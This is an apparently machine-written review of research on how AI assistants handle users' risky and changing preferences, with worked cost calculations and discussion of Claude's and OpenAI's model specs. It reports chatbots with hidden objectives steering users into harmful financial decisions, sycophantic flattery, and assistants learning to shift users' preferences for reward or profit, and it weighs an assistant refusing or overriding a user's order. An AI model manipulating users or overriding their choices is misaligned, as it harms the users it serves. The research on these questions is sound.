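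The participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. Some had tried the advice and found it worked badly, or had checked it against another source. One had relied on an AI response when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

In such cases the later judgement is better informed, but with risky choices it can also be unfair. An investor who takes advice to sell and then sees the price rise will probably think less of the advice, even if it was sound given what anyone knew at the time. A later preference is therefore not the same as a reflective one. Ideally, the assistant would ask after the mood has passed but before the user knows the result. That is easy with a flight booked for next month, but hard with a share whose price the user can check every minute.

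### How an assistant changes what it is trying to learn

The wording of an assistant's questions can change the answers it gets, and an assistant may also influence users by agreeing with them. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, flattering users and favouring the views they already hold, so they might make bold users bolder and timid users more timid.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite. They gave 1,510 American adults a selection from 30 tasks, such as dividing money between savings and a share fund or naming a fair price for a 50% chance of $3. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by an average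 of 0.22 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect, but still did not push people significantly further apart than if they had not chatted.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot became more accurate. A choice about risk often has no correct answer, so moving towards the middle is not necessarily an improvement. People also became more confident in their decisions, including decisions that depended on their own tastes. An assistant could therefore talk a bold user into a more cautious choice, then record it as a firm preference the user already had.

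Conversation doesn't always have such effects. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding. Participants rated the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but neither kind of advice changed their donations.

The danger is greater when the system has an aim that the user doesn't know about. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a study by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives but no instructions on tactics steered people towards harmful financial decisions. Knowing a user's risk attitude might make this easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system could gradually shift a user's preferences in a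 profitable direction while appearing to serve them. The evidence that personal information makes AI systems more persuasive is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies that found a gain of about three percentage points and others that found little or none.

Influence can also come from the model's own attitude to risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models judge the danger of a situation and then decide what to do, in tasks about flying a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing. Five of the models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models also differed less from one another than the study's 100 human participants did. Sun and colleagues did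 not test how these leanings affect users. But when an assistant knows little about its user, its own leaning will probably shape its recommendations, so people with very different attitudes to risk could get similar ones.

### Preferences that the assistant can alter

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model of an AI agent, a fixed reward function scores each action, and the agent tries to maximise the total. Carroll and colleagues make the score depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* that turns situation *s* into *s′* receives the score R_θ(s, a, s′) and may also change θ. If different actions score highest under different states of mind, the agent has no single total to maximise until somebody decides which state's scores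 to use.

Their main example is a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who is then glad to see more conspiracy theories. A trading assistant could face a similar problem. Suppose it sends a user either exciting trade ideas or nothing each week. Ideas make the user thrill-seeking by the following week, while silence keeps or makes them cautious. A cautious user scores a week of ideas at −10, a thrill-seeking user scores it at +10, and both score silence at 0. The user starts cautious, and the assistant plans for a ten-week period.

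| Whose scores count | Ideas every week | Silence every week |
|---|---|---|
| The user's in each week | 80 | 0 |
| The user's at the start | −100 | 0 |
| The user's at the end | 100 | 0 |

Judged week by week, the ideas lead to a loss of 10 in the first week and a gain of 10 in each of the other nine. An assistant that learned from weekly satisfaction ratings could therefore learn to turn its user into a thrill-seeker, even if nobody intended this. Planning only two weeks ahead would remove this incentive, because the first week's loss would cancel the second week's gain. But Carroll and colleagues show that short-term planning can create other bad incentives, such as an incentive to offer clickbait that people enjoy now and resent later.

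Using the scores from the start protects this user, but it would trap a user who signed up while elated by a lucky win. That user's starting preferences favour the ideas, so the assistant would keep sending them after the user had calmed down and bring the elation back.

The numbers do not determine which state of mind the assistant should follow. Suppose the weekly messages instead explained diversified funds to someone too frightened to own any shares, who disliked the messages at first but was later grateful for them. The scores could be the same, yet many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues make this point by telling different stories about the same mathematical model.

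Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for such cases, some of which resemble the answers to the investor's problem. Scoring each moment by the preferences the person has then is close to following the present choice. Scoring everything by the starting preferences is closer to holding to a plan. Another standard, like coherent extrapolated volition, treats one set of preferences as correct, but someone must first decide which set that is. They also propose allowing only behaviour that the user would rate at least as highly as doing nothing, in every state of mind the user could reach. In the trading example, only silence passes this test, because the cautious user objects to every idea. They find that each of the eight standards either risks unwanted influence or can be too restrictive to be useful. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people often manage to help friends whose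 preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

Later work has added data and partial remedies. Keswani and colleagues present their kidney study as a response to calls for evidence on changing preferences, including one from Carroll's group. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences away from how they would have developed under a baseline policy. Suppose a user's willingness to take risks would have risen from 4 to 4.5 out of 10 over a year without the assistant, but rises to 7 with it. The assistant has then caused a shift of 2.5 points, which a one-point limit would prohibit.

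Nobody can observe what the same user would have been like without the assistant. A developer could estimate the assistant's average effect by giving it to some users and not to others, but not its effect on any one person. The design of Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests the simpler check of recording which way a user leans before the assistant offers advice and comparing that with the final order. This could show whether conversations tend to make users bolder or more cautious, but it would miss a slow change over many months in how users lean before the conversation begins.

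## When to carry out, question or delay a risky request

An assistant that cannot tell which preference will last still has to do something with the order in front of it. It has more choices than obeying and refusing. In the opening case, where the investor wants to cancel the sale and buy another $9,000 of shares, there are at least six:

| Action | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Obey | Cancels the sale and buys |
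| Obey after informing | States the odds and the earlier plan, then buys unless the investor stops it |
| Ask | States the same facts and buys nothing until the investor answers |
| Delay | Holds the order until the next day, then asks |
| Keep to the plan | Sells the shares |
| Refuse | Neither buys nor sells, and leaves the investor to trade elsewhere |

Asking or delaying also affects the outcome, because the original sell order is due now. If the assistant lets the sale go through while it waits, it carries out the plan, but if it suspends the sale, the investor keeps $9,000 in a share that was due to be sold. For a short wait, suspending the sale seems the smaller step, because the investor can still sell an hour later at nearly the same price, whereas selling and buying back would cost about $36 in fees.

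### An illustrative calculation

Whether an assistant should carry out a risky order depends on how likely the user is to stand by it once calm and how much harm each mistake would do. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the user would stand by the order. Carrying out an order the user would disown does harm equivalent to $1,000, and holding back one the user would stand by does harm equivalent to $300. The average harm is then 0.3 × 1,000 = $300 from obeying and 0.7 × 300 = $210 from holding back.

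Now let the assistant ask. The interruption costs the user the equivalent of $10, and the answer matches what the user would want when calm 90% of the time. The assistant does whatever the user answers, so the average cost is

10 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 300 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 + 21 + 30 = $61

Asking is much better than either alternative, and it remains the best option whenever the chance that the user would stand by the order is between about 30% and 96%. An assistant that cannot ask should obey only if that chance is above 1,000 ÷ 1,300, or about 77%.

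The 70% is also roughly the chance that a user would stand by an order flagged by the mood detector in the previous section (95 of 135). With the same losses, obeying all 1,000 orders costs an average of $50 an order, asking about every one costs $43.50, and asking only about the flagged ones costs $18.20. A detector can therefore be useful for deciding when to ask even if 70% of its warnings are wrong, because a needless question costs so little.

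### When the user just repeats the order

Flagged orders come from upset users, who may be the least likely to answer as they would when calm. If an upset user always says "yes, do it", the assistant learns nothing from the answer. If it then obeys, the total cost is 10 + 300 = $310, which is worse than obeying without asking. If it ignores the answer and holds back, the total cost is $220, and the user has reason to be annoyed that it asked.

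Real users would fall somewhere in between. Suppose everyone who would stand by the order confirms it when asked, and so does a share q of those who would later regret it. Asking then costs $(10 + 300q), which is less than the $210 cost of holding back if q is below two thirds. So asking is still worthwhile if more than a third of those who would later regret the order decline to confirm it.

If fewer do, a delay may be better than a question. Suppose waiting until the next day costs the user the equivalent of $40. If the user has calmed down by the time the assistant asks, the total cost is 40 + 61 = $101. But if half of users are still upset and repeat the order, the average cost is 40 + 0.5 × 61 + 0.5 × 310 = $225.50, and holding back would have been better. With these figures, the delay is worthwhile only if the mood passes in at least 56% of cases, and the reconsideration experiments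 do not establish whether it would.

Delay is also a poor choice for some orders that the assistant should question. Somebody who wants to book the last seat on a flight may lose it overnight. Waiting could then lose them the whole value of the trip rather than $40, so the assistant should ask at once and accept the answer.

It also matters whether the user can undo the order. An investor who regrets the purchase within the hour can sell the new shares, paying two fees and bearing any change in the price, but a gambler can't get back $600 lost on red. The $1,000 cost assigned to wrongly obeying is therefore too high for orders that users can reverse and usually regret quickly. A developer could reserve delays for orders that users can't reverse or tend to regret only later.

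### Where the sizes of the losses come from

The calculation looks neutral between the four views, but it isn't. It counts an action as wrong when the user would reject it on reflection. Someone who holds another view would put different losses into the same formula:

| Standard | Obey | Hold back | Ask, then follow the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present choice | $0 | $300 | $10 |
| Reflective preference | $300 | $210 | $61 |
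| Prior plan, strictly applied | $1,000 | $0 | $670 |
| Outside standard that forbids the trade | $1,000 | $0 | $670 |

If the user's present choice governs, an order they understand cannot be wrong today because of what they would think tomorrow. Obeying it does no harm, and asking first is only a small nuisance. If the user's plan governs, it doesn't matter whether they would stand by the new order. Asking is then a bad idea, because 66% of users would tell the assistant to go ahead (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) and the assistant would break the plan. A developer who says that an assistant "minimises expected harm" has therefore not told users which view the assistant follows.

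Even within the reflective view, it is hard to justify a loss of $1,000 for wrongly obeying and only $300 for wrongly holding back. Doubling is an even bet, so the harm must come from the investor's attitude to risk. With the two risk functions used earlier, a calm investor with r(p) = p² finds doubling $500 worse than selling, and one with r(p) = √p finds it $414 better. If there is a 70% chance that the calm investor is the bolder one, the expected cost of obeying is 0.3 × 500 = $150 and that of selling is 0.7 × 414 = $290. Obeying is now better than holding back at the same probability.

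Many users may mind a loss they regret more than a gain they missed, but a developer who defends the original figures on that basis is assuming a form of loss aversion on the user's behalf. Asking costs $54 with the new figures and is still the best option. The case for asking depends much less on the sizes of the losses than the choice between obeying and holding back does, at least if the user answers truthfully.

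### How often to ask

An assistant that manages a user's savings for years also has to decide how often to ask about their general attitude to risk. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) study this decision in *Personalized Robo-Advising* for a robo-adviser, a program that invests a client's money automatically.

In the model, a client's risk aversion changes with age, with events in their life, such as a fall in income, and with the market and the economy. The adviser can follow the market and the economy by itself, but it has to ask the client about their life. Recent returns bias the client's answers, which understate risk aversion after a good run, when the client feels exuberant, and overstate it after a bad one.

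An adviser that rarely asks about a client's risk preferences works from old information, but one that asks constantly gets answers that mostly reflect the last few days' returns. Longer gaps between questions reduce this bias because good and bad returns partly cancel out. Capponi and colleagues show that, for a given amount of bias, one frequency brings the adviser's estimate closest to the client's actual risk aversion. The adviser should ask less often if the client is more easily swayed by the market, and more often if the client's circumstances change quickly.

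A simplified version with invented numbers shows why one frequency is best. Suppose asking every T months leads to an error of T from old information and 9/T from bias. Asking monthly gives a total error of 1 + 9 = 10, and asking yearly gives 12 + 0.75 = 12.75. The best interval is three months, with a total error of 3 + 3 = 6. If the bias term were four times as large, the best interval would be six months.

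Some firms already limit how often clients can change their minds about risk. Capponi and colleagues quote the guidelines of Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser, which allowed one change to a client's risk score per month and encouraged people who attempted more than three in a year to try another manager. This rule is blunt, because a client who loses a job, finds another and then has a child has good reasons for three changes in a year.

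The model fits the frightened user, who wants to sell after one bad week, better than the investor who wants to double. Capponi and colleagues assume that losses make clients report too much caution, whereas the investor has become bolder. They also assume that each client has an actual risk aversion behind the biased reports, which is close to the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues reject. A fall in the market both raises the client's actual risk aversion and biases their report of it, so an adviser with only the report would struggle to tell how much of the reported change is real.

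An adviser that knows a client becomes more cautious after losses should put less of the client's money into shares to begin with. Such a client will invest more after gains and less after losses, which makes the final result more variable than it would be for someone with a steady attitude to risk. Similarly, an assistant that expects its user to panic in the first bad week could prevent some conflicts between the user's momentary and reflective preferences by suggesting a smaller holding that the user is more likely to keep.

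Capponi and colleagues also examine how much return for risk clients lose when they get what they want. Shares tend to offer a better return for their risk in a downturn, which is when clients most want to hold fewer of them. Suppose good times and downturns are equally common, and shares earn 5% a year more than a savings account in good times (standard deviation 15%) and 12% more in downturns (standard deviation 18%). A client who always keeps the same proportion in shares gets a Sharpe ratio, the extra return divided by its standard deviation, of 0.502. Halving the proportion in downturns reduces the ratio to 0.444, while raising the proportion by half increases the ratio only to 0.505.

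Capponi and colleagues find the same imbalance in their model and suggest keeping the proportion fixed as a middle ground. That is sensible investment advice, but the Sharpe ratio is an external standard that leaves out the client's sleepless nights, which Railton's ideal adviser would have to consider. Capponi and colleagues also acknowledge that clients who distrust algorithms will be less forgiving if a program overrides their wishes and the market then falls further.

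### What AI companies tell their models

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, addresses such requests in general terms. Claude should attend to what users are asking for, which the document calls their immediate desires, and to the final goals behind the request. It should respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview" and also give weight to their long-term flourishing.

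Askell and colleagues take their examples mostly from programming. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should follow the user's approach. If a user says they will be fired unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Askell and colleagues warn against paternalism and against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. They also think excessive caution has real downsides, so in the calculation above they would not let a developer set the loss from holding back to zero.

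By analogy with the bug, Claude would state its concerns about the investor's order and then buy. But the sell order was also the investor's to make, and Askell and colleagues give no weights for balancing autonomy against long-term flourishing. They tell Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but the investor's two instructions are both clear, and they conflict. Askell and colleagues do apply a reflective standard to how far people should rely on Claude: reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. They don't extend that test to every request a user makes.

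The business that deploys Claude may already have decided how it should handle a risky request. For example, a broker could build a trading app on Claude and instruct it to wait an hour before placing any order that adds to a losing position. Claude should generally follow such an instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. The same investor might therefore have to wait in one app but not in another.

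On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent. The passage closest to the investor's case appears in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026). OpenAI wants GPT to consider both what the user seems to want now and how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, GPT can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

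An assistant that followed this rule could not sell the shares just because it expected the investor to regret buying more. But the plan to sell and the order to buy are both actual decisions rather than predictions, and the rule does not rank them. On Mowshowitz's reading, GPT should check with users when it expects they might not endorse a request on reflection, and should use what it knows of their history without overriding the details of the request. That suggests GPT should ask the investor whether to go ahead, and buy if the answer is yes. It is less clear whether GPT may make an upset investor wait, or how it should treat a "yes" that only repeats the order.

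A user who had asked in advance for a binding limit would be a harder case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's idea of human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That idea could support enforcing the limit, because the user chose it, or lifting it, because the user now chooses otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems open to that complaint, since few people would mind a reminder before sending it.

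Both companies describe how they intend their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. Askell and colleagues concede this about Claude, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### How much authority users want to keep

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks that an agent might do, five in each of nine areas of life, including travel and personal finance. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from every area, so about 58 people judged each task.

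People were more willing to let an agent handle communication and travel than tasks involving their physical health, mental health or jobs. People who trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling wanted less. When answering in their own words, many participants favoured what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work but a person stays involved, oversees it or makes the final decision.

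This supports asking before a large purchase, and it counts against an assistant that sells or refuses on its own judgement. It doesn't settle which of the investor's decisions should be final, because an investor who tells an assistant to enforce a limit whatever they say later has also exercised final authority. The participants were also judging imagined tasks, and someone who says in a survey that they want to approve every trade may tire of doing so within weeks. Wheeler and colleagues cite earlier research in which features that made people think before accepting an AI system's advice reduced over-reliance but made the system less convenient and satisfying to use. The $10 charged for a question in the calculation represents that kind of inconvenience and dissatisfaction.

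### Assistants that prompt reflection

A conversation that helps the user think might do more than a yes-or-no question, particularly if the user would just repeat the order. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that helps people think before a decision without offering opinions or solutions. It sorts what a person has written into feelings and values, outside facts and constraints, and past experience. It then counts the thoughts of each kind and the details that support them. If one kind dominates, it can ask about the kind the person has mentioned least, and if a thought has little supporting detail, it can ask the person to say more.

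Suppose the investor writes that the loss feels humiliating, adds two sentences about why, and mentions that the price is now $9,000. The feelings score 3 (one thought and two supporting details), the facts score 1 and past experience scores 0. The assistant would probably ask whether anything like this had happened before. If the investor remembered doubling a losing stake last year, and how that went, the assistant would have evidence that it couldn't get from a questionnaire about coin flips.

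Tarvirdians and colleagues tested the assistant on 128 people facing a major life decision. Everyone first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked to an assistant for at least ten turns. Half used the new version, and half used a simpler one with the same language model and aims but no record of the kinds of thought the person had expressed. People with the new version more often combined reasoning, emotion and intuition in their language, and felt better supported in considering all three. The simpler version led people towards similar reflections, dominated by the language of reasoning.

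That difference matters to the dispute over whether emotion distorts a choice. An assistant that turns every conversation into a list of costs and benefits has already sided with those who would discount the investor's feelings. The new version also includes questions about feelings, and Tarvirdians and colleagues want it to respect someone's deliberate decision to leave a consideration out.

The experiment gives no direct evidence that such conversations improve decisions, because nobody made a decision during it. Tarvirdians and colleagues measured the words people used and how well supported they felt. Participants had chosen their own topics and typically rated their clarity about the decision at 4 out of 5, so they were probably in a better state to reflect than someone who has just lost $1,000. Tarvirdians and colleagues also describe a system, which they credit to Reicherts and colleagues,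 that is closer to the investor's case. It asked investors for their reasons and then pointed out facts they had overlooked, to stop them fixating on one piece of information.
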